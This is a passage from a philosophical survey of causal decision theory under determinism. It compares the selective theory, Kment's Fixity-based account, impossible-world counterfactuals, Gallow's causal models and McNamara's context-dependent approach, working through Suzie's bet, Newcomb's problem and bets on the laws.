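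U_R(raise) = (0.47 × (−1) + 0.06 × 10) / 0.53 = 0.25

U_R(lower) = (0.47 × 1 − 0.06 × 10) / 0.53 = −0.25

So she should raise her hand. If her credence in R is only 0.02, with the rest divided equally between P and Q, raising has a value of −0.57 and lowering has a value of 0.57, so she should lower it. Ordinary causal decision theory recommends raising her hand whatever her credences are, because raising is better in every column.

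In the case that Sandgren and Williamson call *Partial Determination*, each state rules out one of three acts and leaves the other two open.

| | P: rules out A1 | Q: rules out A2 | R: rules out A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 100 (struck out) | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 10 | 0 (struck out) | 10 |
| A3 | 10 | 10 | 0 (struck out) |

If the agent thinks the three states are equally likely, the ordinary causal values are 33.3 for A1 and 6.7 for each of the others, so by this calculation she should choose A1. But A1 pays nothing in any combination the laws of nature allow. Once she removes the impossible combinations, A1 is worth 0 and A2 and A3 are worth 10 each, so she may choose either A2 or A3.

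Letting her credences change as she deliberates doesn't help much. As she leans towards A1, she becomes less confident of P, and A1 looks worse. Sandgren and Williamson apply Joyce's rules of deliberation and find that she reaches equilibrium when her credence that she will choose A1 is 17/19. All three acts are then worth about 5.3, so either she may choose A1 or she should randomise in a way that heavily favours it.

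### Why this is not evidential decision theory

The selective values in Suzie's original bet and in Partial Determination equal the evidential values, so one might suspect that Sandgren and Williamson exclude a cell because the act is conclusive evidence against the state, which would be evidential reasoning.

They reply that they remove outcomes based on the agent's unconditional beliefs about what the laws allow, not because an outcome has zero credence *given the act*. They hold these beliefs fixed while she deliberates. After removing the outcomes that the beliefs rule out, she ignores anything else her act might be evidence for.

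The bet with three states shows that this makes a practical difference. Suppose that if the past leaves Suzie's act open, she is equally likely to raise or lower her hand. With credences of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, the evidential values are

EV(raise) = (0.47 × (−1) + 0.03 × 10) / 0.50 = −0.34

EV(lower) = (0.47 × 1 − 0.03 × 10) / 0.50 = 0.34

An evidential reasoner therefore lowers her hand, while Suzie, following the selective theory, raises hers. When the evidential reasoner evaluates raising, she discards every history in which she lowers her hand. Suzie discards only the state that makes raising unlawful. She keeps the full 0.06 for R, including the histories in which she lowers her hand, because she could lawfully have raised it in those histories.

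### Kment's Fixity principle

Kment starts from the idea that a deliberating agent should accept the facts her decision doesn't affect and ask which option is best given those facts. A fact is *unaffected* if it isn't a causal consequence of her decision and is distinct from her options. These facts include the laws of nature, any future events that her decision has no bearing on and, barring backwards causation, the whole past. Kment's principle, *Fixity*, requires that if she is certain that something is an unaffected fact, she remains certain of it whichever act she supposes.

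Suzie is certain that, under the actual laws, P is false if she raises her hand and true if she lowers it. She can't affect this connection, so she must hold it fixed when she supposes either act. Raising her hand is then worth −1 and lowering it is worth 1. The formula with small miracles violates Fixity because it gives weight to worlds where she raises her hand and P is true.

Fixity protects only what an agent is certain of. Schwarz argues in *Decision-making under determinism* that an agent can't hold fixed both the past and the laws while she varies her choice, but Fixity doesn't require this of Suzie. She is certain of determinism but uncertain about the distant past, so when she supposes different acts, she can give weight to different pasts that she already thinks possible. Fixity is therefore weaker than the rule in Elga's second proof, which would keep all her credences about such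 matters unchanged.

The principle needs a fine-grained notion of a fact. Under determinism, the laws together with yesterday's state of the world entail the whole of history, and so do the laws together with tomorrow's state, so the two descriptions are true in exactly the same possible worlds. But an agent deciding today may affect tomorrow's state, while she can't affect the laws or yesterday's state. Kment accepts that whether a fact is unaffected depends partly on what the fact is about.

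### Expected real value

Kment defines the *real value* of an act as the value of its outcome in worlds where the agent performs the act and every fact the act doesn't affect is as it actually is. He assumes that the act and those facts together determine the outcome. If the million is in the opaque box and nothing rules out either act, the real value of taking one box is 1,000,000 and the real value of taking both is 1,001,000.

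If the unaffected facts exclude an act, no possible world contains both the act and those facts, so the act has no real value. Gibbard and Harper's formula in effect replaces the missing value with an approximation, taken from the worlds where the act is performed that match the unaffected facts as closely as possible. With Lewis's counterfactuals, those worlds contain a small miracle. On Kment's account, the agent instead estimates the act's real value on the assumption that it has one, just as her fully informed self would assign values only to acts that the facts leave open.

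Let ◇A be the claim that A is compatible with all the unaffected facts, and let b be a complete description of what those facts might be. Then

U(A) = Σ Cr(b | ◇A) · V(A and b).

Kment takes no position on whether an agent is free to do something that the unaffected facts rule out. Someone who thinks Suzie is free to raise her hand even when P is true can still accept the formula.

How the formula behaves depends on whether the agent thinks that the unaffected facts settle what she will do.

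- If she is certain that they leave A open, she is already certain of ◇A, and assuming it changes none of her credences. The closest worlds where she does A then match the actual world in every unaffected fact, so the real value of A is the value that Gibbard and Harper's counterfactuals give it. She follows causal decision theory.
- If she is certain that they settle whether she does A, then they are compatible with A exactly when she does A. Conditioning on ◇A is then the same as conditioning on A, and the outcome in each remaining case is the one that actually occurs. She follows evidential decision theory.
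- If she is unsure, her estimate is an average of the two. Let Det be the claim that the unaffected facts settle what she does. Then

U(A) = Cr(Det | ◇A) × EV(A, given Det) + Cr(not Det | ◇A) × U_c(A, given not Det),

where U_c is the causal value.

Take an agent in Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable predictor. She is equally likely to take one box or both, and her credence in Det is 0.5. Suppose that the predictor's reliability doesn't depend on Det. When she evaluates one-boxing, she sets aside the cases in which the facts determine that she takes both boxes, which have a credence of 0.25. Of the remaining 0.75, a third belongs to cases in which Det is true. The same holds for two-boxing, so

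U(one box) = 1/3 × 990,000 + 2/3 × 500,000 ≈ 663,333

U(both boxes) = 1/3 × 11,000 + 2/3 × 501,000 ≈ 337,667

### Whether a determinist must take one box

For a convinced determinist, Kment's theory coincides with evidential decision theory, so it gives her every verdict that causal decision theorists wanted to avoid. She takes one box whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% reliable, and she would pay a large sum to avoid looking into the opaque box. In the smoking case, she abstains unless the tickle defence applies.

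Even a small credence in determinism is enough to favour one-boxing in the Newcomb example. The evidential part of the average favours one box by 979,000 and the causal part favours both boxes by 1,000, so one-boxing has the higher average once Det has more than 1/980 of the weight. This happens when the agent's credence in Det is above 2/981, or about 0.2%. Kment can therefore recommend two-boxing with these prizes only to someone who is almost certain that the past and the laws leave her choice open, and few people who have thought about determinism could be that confident.

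Since causal dominance favours taking both boxes in all these cases, Kment has to restrict it. His *Restricted Dominance* applies only to states that would be the same whichever act the agent did, and in which her credence is the same whether she assumes that the first act is open, that the second is open, or neither. If she is certain that her choice is open, her credence that the opaque box contains the million is 0.5 in each case, and she may reason that two-boxing is better whatever the box contains. If she is certain of determinism, that credence is 0.99 assuming that one-boxing is open and 0.01 assuming that two-boxing is, so the argument doesn't apply. It doesn't apply to Suzie either, because her credence in P is 0 assuming that she can raise her hand and 1 assuming that she can lower it.

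Kment derives this restriction from his theory, so it can't independently support that theory. The independent evidence against unrestricted dominance is Suzie's bet, where the principle recommends a certain loss. One can reject unrestricted dominance and still defend two-boxing. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells also reject the principle because of counterexamples, but they defend taking both boxes with a different principle, which links rational choice to guidance and to maximising actual value.

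Sandgren and Williamson's determinist usually takes both boxes. She knows that the past and the laws exclude one of her acts, but as far as she knows, the million could be there with either act. She therefore has no combination of act and outcome to remove, and the ordinary causal calculation applies. But if she is certain that the past and the laws guarantee a correct forecast, she must remove the combinations in which she takes one box and finds nothing, or takes both and finds a million. The remaining values are 1,000,000 for one box and 1,000 for both, so she takes one box. Sandgren and Williamson leave it open whether she should also remove outcomes excluded by an oracle, a time traveller or a God who foreordains events.

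Solomon (2022), in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, grants that the selective theory avoids Ahmed's counterexamples and allows a determinist to deliberate. He doubts that it can also recommend taking both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem, which was the original reason for having a causal theory. The guaranteed forecast already seems to be an exception. A causal decision theorist might tolerate one exception, but dividing up the states raises a more general difficulty.

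### How finely to divide the states

Suppose a determinist facing the 99% reliable predictor splits each of the usual two columns by what the past and the laws determine she will do. If she is equally likely to choose either option, her table is as follows.

| | Million; facts determine one box (0.495) | Million; facts determine both (0.005) | Empty; facts determine one box (0.005) | Empty; facts determine both (0.495) |
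|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | struck out | $0 | struck out |
| Take both | struck out | $1,001,000 | struck out | $1,000 |

Scaling up the remaining credences gives 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for both, which are the evidential values. The selective formula is now the same as Kment's. If each column specifies all the unaffected facts, striking out the columns that exclude an act is the same as assuming that the act is open.

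Sandgren and Williamson can reject this table because their columns are dependency hypotheses, which specify only how the outcomes depend on the agent's acts. Once she knows whether the million is there, learning what the past determines about her choice doesn't add to what she knows about how much each act would pay. They conclude that the extra detail doesn't belong in the table.

That reply is principled, but a case of Kment's raises a problem for it. Yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 40% chance of heads. Suzie, who is certain of determinism, wins $1 by raising her hand if P is true *or* the coin landed heads. She wins $1 by lowering it if P is true *and* the coin landed tails. Otherwise she gets nothing. Her act is no evidence about the coin. She should lower her hand. If she raises it, P is false, so she wins only if the coin landed heads, a 40% chance. If she lowers it, P is true,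 so she wins if the coin landed tails, a 60% chance.

Kment argues that the selective theory wrongly recommends raising. The laws allow both winning and losing with each act, so he finds no outcome to remove, and the ordinary causal calculation favours raising. Sandgren and Williamson say to remove act-state combinations, which eliminates two cells but leaves the advice the same. The table shows the case where her credence in P is 0.5.

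| | Heads (0.4) | Tails, P true (0.3) | Tails, P false (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | $1 | $1 (struck out) | $0 |
| Lower | $0 | $1 | $0 (struck out) |

Raising is now worth 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 and lowering 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. The error comes from the heads column, which combines heads with P true and heads with P false because their payoffs are the same. If Suzie splits that column too, she gets the right values, 0.4 for raising and 0.6 for lowering.

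Sandgren and Williamson would therefore need a reason to split the heads column here but not the million column in Newcomb's problem. Their definition of a dependency hypothesis doesn't provide that reason, because splitting either column wouldn't change any act's payoff.

### When the agent is only nearly certain

Teddy Seidenfeld objected in 1984 to theories that treat a predictor who is certain to be right differently from one who is almost certain to be right. Sandgren and Williamson face a similar question, although a predictor's accuracy isn't their reason for striking out cells. The question arises if Suzie is only 99% confident that P determines that she lowers her hand, and 99% confident that the falsity of P determines that she raises it. They describe three possible policies without choosing one.

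Under the *strict* policy, she strikes out a cell only if she is certain that it involves a violation. She counts all four cells and raises her hand, just as she would count the improbable combinations in Newcomb's problem and take both boxes.

Under the *threshold* policy, high confidence is enough. If the threshold is 0.99, she strikes out the two cells and lowers her hand, but she would keep them if her confidence were 0.9899. Sandgren and Williamson suggest that the threshold may be vague, so that what she ought to do is sometimes indeterminate. But even a vague threshold ignores the size of the prize. If raising her hand paid a billion dollars when P was true, a roughly 1% chance that she could lawfully win it would surely matter.

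The third policy is to strike out a cell when she *knows* that it involves a violation. It draws on Brian Weatherson's view that an agent may leave a state out of a decision table exactly when she knows that it doesn't obtain. What counts as knowledge may depend on the stakes, which would help with the billion-dollar case. But on this policy, two people with the same credences and desires could get different advice because only one of them knows that a cell involves a violation.

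Kment's theory needs no cut-off for credences. Suppose that Suzie's credence in P is 0.5 whether or not her act is predetermined. When she assumes that raising is open, she sets aside only the 0.495 of her credence that P is true and determines that she lowers her hand. That gives

U(raise) = (0.495 × (−1) + 0.005 × 10 + 0.005 × (−1)) / 0.505 = −0.89

| Policy at 99% confidence | Raise | Lower |
|---|---|---|
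| Selective, strict | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| Selective, threshold of 0.99 | −1 | 1 |
| Kment | −0.89 | 0.89 |

Kment's two values get closer as her credence that her act is predetermined falls. Both values are zero when that credence is 0.9, and below 0.9 she should raise her hand.

His advice still changes abruptly as the *chances* of an agent's acts approach 1, as it did in the chancy version of Suzie's bet. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who is certain that the past and the laws give one of her acts a chance of 0.9999, without determining which act she performs, should take both boxes. If she becomes certain that the past and the laws determine her act, she should take only one box.

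Kment replies that the credences this advice depends on also jump. On the assumption that one-boxing is open, her credence in the million goes from 0.5 to 0.99, because if determinism is true, and only then, that assumption excludes the cases in which she takes both boxes. This explains the jump, but it will satisfy only those who already agree that she should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is open.

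Ahmed argues in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015) that it is irrational to let the predictor's infallibility make a difference, and that the temptation to do so is a well-documented cognitive illusion. In Sandgren and Williamson's account of the argument, any fallible predictor can be described as a lottery between a predictor who is certainly right and one who is certainly wrong. Averaging over the two gives the evidential values, which favour one-boxing. Anyone who takes one box when the predictor is certainly right would then seem committed to taking one box in every case.

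Sandgren and Williamson answer that "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" are not dependency hypotheses, so a causal theorist can't use them as columns in the decision table. That is fair, because the forecast was made yesterday and whether it is right depends on what the agent does now. Their reply rules out the calculation, but it doesn't explain why a guarantee should matter so much more than near-certainty.

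### Bets on the laws

The case of Alice, who only wants to tell the truth about the deterministic law L, also tests both theories. On Kment's theory, endorsing L is worth her credence in L given that she can endorse it, and denying L is worth her credence that L is false given that she can deny it. Suppose L's only rival is an indeterministic theory that leaves both acts open, and she is equally likely to endorse or deny L. Then endorsing L is worth 0.495/0.505 = 0.98 and denying it is worth 0.01/0.505 = 0.02, so she endorses L.

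But Kment doesn't always recommend endorsing the more probable theory. In his example, an agent in a room with three blackboards is certain that exactly one of them carries a true message and that a random device chose which one.

| Message | Credence |
|---|---|
| L is true, and with yesterday's state it determines that she denies L | 0.6 |
| L is true, and with yesterday's state it determines that she endorses L | 0.1 |
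| L is false, the laws are indeterministic, and the chance that she endorses L is 1/7 | 0.3 |

Her credence in L is 0.7, and it stays at 0.7 given either act. If endorsing L is open, the first message is false, and the probability that L is true is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. If denying L is open, the second message is false, and the probability that L is false is 0.3/0.9 = 0.33. On Kment's theory, she should therefore deny L.

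He finds this plausible on reflection. The device was three times as likely to choose the third board as the second, and nothing she does now can change that, so the ratio should stay the same when she supposes that she endorses L. Yet of the people in her position, 70% of those who endorse L are right, compared with 30% of those who deny it. After writing her denial, she would still be 70% confident that L is true. Ahmed's original case produced the same discomfort, though it now arises only with rather special evidence.

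The selective theory doesn't help Alice. She has no idea what L implies about her choice, so she can't identify any outcome as unlawful and excludes none from the calculation. The causal calculation therefore still favours denying L. Williamson and Sandgren treat her case as a separate problem, which they trace to the standard account of counterfactuals.

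## Changing the counterfactual rather than the decision rule

The selective theory and Kment's theory change the formula that causal decision theorists use. An alternative is to keep the formula and change the account of what would happen if the agent acted differently.

Alice's choice about whether to endorse L shows why that might work. If the columns of her table are simply "L is true" and "L is false", Lewis's formula gives 0.99 for endorsing L and 0.01 for denying it, so it correctly favors endorsing L. Gibbard and Harper's formula favors denying L if the counterfactuals are evaluated using small miracles, although the two formulas are supposed to express one theory. Williamson and Sandgren explain that the counterfactual calculation uses different columns, such as "she would be right if she endorsed L, and also right if she denied it". They think the simple columns are correct, because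 Alice has no influence over L and its truth determines which act succeeds. To keep those columns, a causal decision theorist needs a reading of the counterfactuals on which, if L is true, Alice would be right if she endorsed it and wrong if she denied it.

### The same past, the same laws and a different act

One such reading builds on Nolan's *Causal Counterfactuals and Impossible Worlds*. We would not normally say that if someone had eaten lunch at a different café, the laws of nature would have been different. Nobody tries to change the level of petrol in a car by changing the laws, and few people who regret what they did blame the laws for it. It sounds just as odd to say that the early universe would have been different. But if determinism is true, no possible world has our past, our laws and a different lunch.

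Nolan therefore allows impossible worlds into the semantics. One can model a world as a set of propositions that need not include everything its members entail. Such a set can contain our past, our laws and "Alice denies L" but leave out "Alice endorses L", even if the past and the laws entail that she endorses it. Counterfactuals about mathematics give some independent support for this approach. "If 27 × 4 were 131, then 131 would be composite" sounds true, and "if 27 × 4 were 131, then 27 × 4 would be 1,310" sounds false. On the standard semantics both are trivially true, because there is no possible world where 27 × 4 is 131.

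To apply this to decisions, Williamson and Sandgren change Lewis's ranking of worlds by dropping the assumption that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one, and by giving priority to matching our past and our laws. They also need a rule, which they call *Localised Impossibility*, to stop impossibilities from spreading. Under this rule, the more impossible facts or events a world contains, the further it is from ours, other things being equal. A world where every proposition is true is therefore extremely remote, much further away than a world just like ours except that Thomas Hobbes secretly squared the circle.

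Without this rule, the bad advice would return. Suppose L is true and Alice in fact endorses it. In one impossible world, she both denies and endorses L. That world matches ours in one more respect than a world where she only denies L, and since she endorses a truth there, she still gets what she wants. She would then seem to lose nothing by denying L. Localised Impossibility makes the world where she does both more distant, because that world contains an extra contradiction.

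With the rule in place, Alice would be right if she endorsed L exactly when L is true, and she would be right if she denied L exactly when L is false. So

U(endorse) = Cr(L) = 0.99

U(deny) = Cr(not L) = 0.01,

whatever she expects to do. Ahmed's argument assumed that a deterministic law can't hold in two worlds that share a past and contain different acts, and impossible worlds are exempt from that. The same ranking gives the right answer in *Betting on History*, because it holds the past fixed too.

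Critics object that causal decision theory reasons about worlds that physics rules out. The worlds used in this defence fit that description, and they could not exist under any other laws either. The blog post about the robot Chell accused causal decision theorists of imagining worlds of this kind. Williamson and Sandgren count their use in decision theory as a point in favour of impossible worlds.

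### What a contradictory outcome is worth

Schwarz had considered a similar idea in *Decision-making under determinism*. In Leonard Savage's 1954 version of decision theory, an act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. One state could be "L is true, and the early universe was in a state from which L leads to a lowered arm", and the act of raising the arm could assign it the outcome "she signals something false". This approach gives the intuitive answer even when the agent bets on L and the past together, a case where evidential decision theory also tells her to reject a conjunction she strongly believes.

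The outcome itself bothered Schwarz. If she raised her arm, would L still be true, would the early universe still have been in that state, and would her arm be up? If the answer is yes each time, the outcome is contradictory, and it is unclear what value to assign it. If she may not combine the three answers, it is unclear how to calculate the value of the act.

Williamson and Sandgren reply that the things that would be true need not include everything that follows from them, and that an impossible world gets its value from the outcome that holds there. This is enough for Alice, who cares only about whether she speaks truly, but it works less well for an agent who cares about the contradiction. Suppose Frank, the philosopher who staked his career on a law, wants most of all that nothing ever breaks it. Nolan distinguishes what is true *according to* an impossible world from what is true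 *about* it. According to the world where Frank acts differently, his law may hold without exception, but it is true about that world that his act conflicts with its past and his law. If the world's value depends on what is true according to it, Frank should be content with it, even though it contains the conflict he dreads.

Allowing impossible worlds also doesn't change the verdict in Suzie's case. If P is true, it would still be true if she raised her hand, and she would win $10, so raising it is still better by 9. Williamson and Sandgren think this verdict is wrong and add their selective theory to avoid it. They also need the theory for the version of Alice's case in which a physicist has told her that L determines that she won't endorse it. With impossible worlds alone, endorsing L would still be worth 0.99. The selective theory excludes the combination in which L is true and she endorses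 it, so endorsing is worth 0 and denying is worth 0.01.

The combined theory therefore uses impossible worlds only when an agent doesn't know which act the laws exclude. It gives weight to the two cells that Elga sets to zero, and so rejects his assumption that suppositions follow the ordinary laws of probability. By adding the selective theory, Williamson and Sandgren also give up dominance reasoning when the agent is certain which combinations the laws forbid.

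### Reading the bet as a bet about the actual world

For readers who dislike impossible worlds, Williamson and Sandgren offer an alternative that keeps Lewis's small miracles and reinterprets the bet. When scientists debate whether L is true, the debate is about the laws of *this* world, not those of a world where someone writes a different conclusion. Let L@ be the proposition that the actual world obeys L, where "the actual world" is a *rigid designator*, an expression that refers to the same thing whichever possible world we consider. Ahmed used the same device when he included "of the actual world" in P.

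Suppose again that L is true and Alice endorses it. In the closest world where she denies it, a small miracle has made L false. But L@ is about our world, so it is still true there. If her paper is about L@, her denial would therefore be wrong. Endorsing L@ is worth 0.99 and denying it 0.01. Her calculation still includes physically impossible worlds, but the miracles in them no longer affect whether she is right.

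This reading has two awkward consequences. First, L@ has the same truth value in every possible world, so a theory that measures credence over sets of possible worlds would allow it only a credence of 0 or 1. The reading therefore needs a richer account of belief. Second, if the Alice of the miraculous world says "the actual world does not obey L", she is right about her own world, yet the calculation counts her as wrong. Williamson and Sandgren admit this is odd but attribute it to the way the reference of words like "actual" shifts from speaker to speaker.

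A critic can also simply stipulate that the bet is about L and not L@. Their answer is a requirement on states called *act-state independence*. For every dependency hypothesis K and every act A,

K is true if and only if A □→ K.

If a state holds, it would have held whatever the agent did. Their slogan is "you can't make a difference to how you can make a difference". Most versions of causal decision theory don't state this requirement, because ordinary states such as "it is raining" meet it automatically.

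In the bet on plain L, which state holds can depend on what Alice does. Let C be the hypothesis that Alice would be right if she endorsed L and also right if she denied it. If L is true and she endorses it, C holds. If she had denied it, L would have been false, and in that world it need not be true that she would be right if she endorsed L. So C might have failed if she had acted differently. Williamson and Sandgren conclude that the bet on plain L is not a coherent decision, and that causal decision theory need not give any advice about it. They think it seems obvious that she should endorse L because people confuse L with L@. Someone who accepts impossible worlds doesn't need this step, because they treat L and L@ the same way.

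The critic can make the states rigid too. "It is actually the case that she would be right either way" passes the independence test, and with such states the advice to deny L returns. Williamson and Sandgren reply that "dependency hypothesis" is a technical term, so causal decision theorists can define it to exclude rigid states. This is the weakest part of the proposal. It allows rigid reference in the bet but not in the states, mainly because this produces the right verdict.

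The rigid reading also creates a new problem, which Williamson and Sandgren call *Betting on Betting*. Let B@ be the proposition that you actually take the bet on offer. The bet costs $10 if B@ is true and pays $100 if it is false, and declining leaves you where you are. If b is your credence that you will bet, then

U(bet) = −10b + 100(1 − b) = 100 − 110b.

Someone who rarely gambles and has a credence of 0.2 that she will bet should therefore value betting at $78, though everyone who bets loses $10. The selective theory excludes the $100 prize because, if B@ is false, the past and the laws determined that she would not bet. If her choice were undetermined, however, betting would break no law, and excluding the prize would require a different reason.

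Elga's proof doesn't cover a bet on the rigid version of his D, because it treats propositions as sets of possible worlds. For a bet on plain D, Williamson and Sandgren reject *Bet*, because they deny that the agent faces a genuine decision. Elga points out that their argument assumes both small miracles and states that settle the outcome, so it leaves open whether states of another kind would pass. But his second proof suggests that looking for other kinds of states won't help.

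### Gallow's causal models

Gallow wants to accept both of the following claims about an agent in a deterministic world:

- If she had chosen differently, no law would have been violated.
- If she had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.

Dorr's principle of Closure lets us combine these claims and conclude that she would have made the same choice after all. Gallow rejects Closure and so avoids the contradiction.

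He tests his account on two bets with the same payoffs. One is on the proposition that no law is ever violated, and the other is on the proposition that the universe began in a particular state, c. The agent is certain of both propositions.

| | The proposition is true | The proposition is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet *a* | $10 | $0 |
| Bet *b* | $1 | $11 |

She should obviously take *a*. But, as with Alice and *Betting on History*, causal decision theory recommends *b* if the proposition would have been false had she chosen differently. This result follows from small miracles in the bet on the laws and from lawful changes to the past in the bet on the initial conditions.

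On Gallow's semantics, a counterfactual is true if some *correct* causal model makes it true after an intervention on the act. A model of the bet on the laws needs only three variables: A is 1 if she takes *a* and 0 if she takes *b*, M is 1 if there is a miracle and 0 if not, and W is her winnings in dollars.

W := 10·A·(1 − M) + 11·(1 − A)·M + (1 − A)·(1 − M)

She actually takes *a* and there is no miracle, so A is 1, M is 0 and W is 10. To find out what would have happened if she had taken *b*, we set A to 0 and leave M at 0, which makes W 1. Bet *a* is worth $10 and bet *b* is worth $1, as they should be.

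Anyone can write down a convenient model, so Gallow has to say when a model is correct. A model with a single equation must meet three conditions:

1. The variables are distinct from one another, which requires at least that every combination of their values be possible.
2. The equation holds in every world not too different from ours in which the variables on its right-hand side take any of their possible values.
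3. None of the variables on the right-hand side influences another.

The third condition looks hard to meet. If the nearby worlds contain small miracles, there is a miracle in every world where she takes *b* and none in our world, where she takes *a*, so her choice seems to influence whether there is a miracle. Gallow replies that our world is not the only relevant world where she takes *a*. In others she takes it in a slightly different way, and those worlds contain miracles too, so whether there is a miracle doesn't depend on which bet she takes.

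This departs from the usual assumption that no other world is as close to ours as ours is, and Gallow defends the departure with a historical example. Without the birth of Jesus there would have been no Catholic Church, no Reformation and no Defenestration of Prague, which set off a religious war in 1618. If our world were the only relevant one in which he was born, his birth would count as causally sufficient for the Defenestration. But if his birth had gone slightly differently, the next sixteen centuries might have gone very differently, so we should also consider worlds where he was born in a slightly different way. A similar argument shows that her choice doesn't influence whether the initial conditions were c, and it holds whether the nearby worlds contain miracles or different pasts.

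One correct model thus contains her act and the laws, and another contains her act and the initial conditions. No correct model contains all three, because c and the absence of miracles entail that she takes *a*, which violates the first condition. So Gallow can say that the laws would have held and that the past would have been the same, but his semantics does not determine whether both would have been true *together*. He has an independent reason for the condition, which he can illustrate with a die. A roll of five is both high and odd, and without the condition a model could treat these as separate causes of winning. It would then imply, absurdly, that if the die had not landed high it would still have landed odd.

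The worlds that Gallow uses to test a model may or may not be physically impossible, but he never describes a complete world in which the agent takes *b* while the past and the laws stay the same. He gives up the single supposition rule from Elga's proof. Suppose again that the agent has a credence of 0.8 in D and 0.5 in H, and that the test worlds contain small miracles. On the supposition that she keeps her hand down, D and H keep these credences, which add up to 1.3. But D and H can't both be true if her hand is down, and no probability function can give two incompatible propositions a total above 1.

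Suzie's bet is harder for this theory than Gallow's own two bets, because the verdict depends on which nearby worlds he uses. If they contain small miracles, P doesn't depend on her act, and she should raise her hand and lose a dollar. If they obey our laws, P is false in every nearby world where she raises her hand and true in every one where she lowers it. By Gallow's conditions, she influences whether P is true, so she should lower her hand. He can get the intuitive verdict only by choosing between miracles and altered pasts, a choice his semantics was meant to make unnecessary.

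### Schwarz's objections to Gallow

Schwarz raised eleven objections in the blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, and Gallow answered them in the comments. Several concern causal models in general. In one example, borrowed from Bennett, a dam bursts and sweeps away the cars on a valley road. If there had been no cars on the road at that moment, nobody would have opened an inquiry into vanishing cars. But an intervention that removes the cars at that moment while leaving their earlier arrival in place implies that there would have been an inquiry.

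Other objections concern choices that involve both the laws and the past. Gallow discusses a bet on the conjunction that no law fails and that the initial conditions were c. He thinks it is unclear what the agent should do because, as in his reply to Hedden, she may control the conjunction even if she controls neither part alone.

Schwarz replies with a different combination. Suppose the agent should accept a deal that pays if no law fails, and should also accept a deal that pays if the initial conditions were c. Someone then offers her a single deal that pays the sum of the two. No correct model covers this deal, so the theory doesn't settle whether she should accept it, even though she would get exactly the same from accepting the two deals separately. Gallow answers that it can be reasonable to bet that a coin you flip won't land heads, and reasonable to bet that it won't land tails, but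 not to bet that it will land neither heads nor tails. This is true of a bet on a conjunction, which pays only if both propositions are true. Schwarz's combined deal also pays something if only one of them is true, so Gallow's answer doesn't apply to it.

Another objection uses a claim about the laws that is weak enough to fit into a model with the past. Suppose the laws contain a constant that could be 0 or 1 and is in fact 1. With the constant at 1, the initial conditions lead to a certain past event and to the agent declining a bet that the event never happened. With the constant at 0, the same initial conditions lead to her accepting the bet, and the event never happens. Suppose also that the model's variable for the laws represents only the claim that laws of this general form hold without exception. This claim and the initial conditions are compatible with either act, so one model can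 include the claim, the initial conditions and her act. With the claim and the initial conditions held fixed, the model implies that if she had accepted the bet, the event would never have happened.

Gallow first denied that the model was correct by his conditions, then conceded that it was. He proposed restoring a requirement from his earlier work, that an equation must stay correct in the worlds the suppositions lead to. This blocks the example, but Schwarz finds it strange to test a model of our world's causal structure in worlds whose causal structure may differ.

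Schwarz's most serious objection is about completeness. We would expect two correct but partial models to fit together into a larger one. Gallow agrees that nobody yet knows how to build such a model with overlapping variables, and calls it a worthwhile project. Schwarz points out that Gallow should hope the project fails, because a complete model would leave his theory no longer distinct from existing ones. A model that contained the agent's act, the laws and the initial conditions would have to specify what happens to the laws and initial conditions when she acts differently. Either a law fails, the initial conditions change, or the result is contradictory, and other philosophers have already defended all three options.

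### Letting the decision determine what stays fixed

McNamara thinks causal decision theorists are wrong to look for one list of facts to hold fixed in every decision. In ordinary counterfactuals, the facts we hold fixed vary with the conversation. In one conversation we can accept that if Caesar had fought in Korea he would have used nuclear weapons, and in another that he would have used catapults. Sometimes we even hold fixed a fact about what happens after the supposed act. If you decline a bet on heads while an indeterministic coin is in the air and it then lands heads, most people agree that you would have won if you had accepted.

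On McNamara's account, the context determines a question, and the possible answers divide the worlds under consideration into cells. The closest world in which the agent acts differently must lie in the same cell as the world we start from. In a decision, the question is how the things she cares about depend causally on what she does. Each cell must be causally independent of her act and compatible with every option, and a cell and an act together must determine the outcome. These cells are like Lewis's dependency hypotheses, except that they specify only what is relevant to the decision.

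For Alice, the question is whether L is true. If L is true, it would still have been true had she written something else, so endorsing L is worth 0.99 and denying it is worth 0.01. In Newcomb's problem, the question is whether the million is in the box, so the contents stay fixed and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing.

In McNamara's version of Suzie's bet, she is almost certain that a particular system of deterministic laws, L, is true, and P describes a past state from which L leads to a lowered hand. One table for her decision has the columns P and not-P. The following table has the same payoffs as that one in every world she thinks may be actual.

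| | L is true | L is false, P is true | L is false, P is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the hand | −$1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Lower it | $1 | $1 | −$10 |

With P fixed, raising is better in every column, but with L fixed, lowering is better in the column that gets almost all her credence. She can't hold both fixed, since L and P together exclude raising her hand. McNamara proposes using the finest division of worlds that is coarser than both tables. Here that is a single cell containing every world, so she holds nothing fixed beyond what she already believes.

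When so little is fixed, many worlds could count as closest, and McNamara needs a way to average over them. She can use an imaginary urn that contains every world she thinks may be actual. She draws the worlds one at a time without replacement, with probabilities that match her credences, and worlds drawn earlier count as closer. "If she raised her hand, she would lose $1" is true on a given ordering if she loses $1 in the first hand-raising world drawn. The probability that it is true equals her credence that she loses $1 given that she raises her hand. The calculation is therefore the evidential one, with values very close to −1 for raising and 1 for lowering.

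In Newcomb's problem, she must draw the later worlds from the same cell as the first. If the first world has a million in the box, so does the first two-boxing world after it, even though she gives only 0.005 credence to worlds where she takes both boxes and the million is there. This is how the same procedure can recommend lowering the hand and taking both boxes.

All the worlds in the urn are ones she thinks may be actual, so McNamara's theory uses no world that she is certain is physically impossible. He notes that it avoids Kment's charge of wishful thinking. The theory accepts Elga's *Bet* but rejects *Two-box*, and it gives up a single supposition rule for every decision. It also handles the bet on what the past and the laws, whatever they are, determine that Suzie does. Every way of dividing the worlds by that proposition excludes one of her acts, so the theory leaves all of them in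 one cell, and she should lower her hand.

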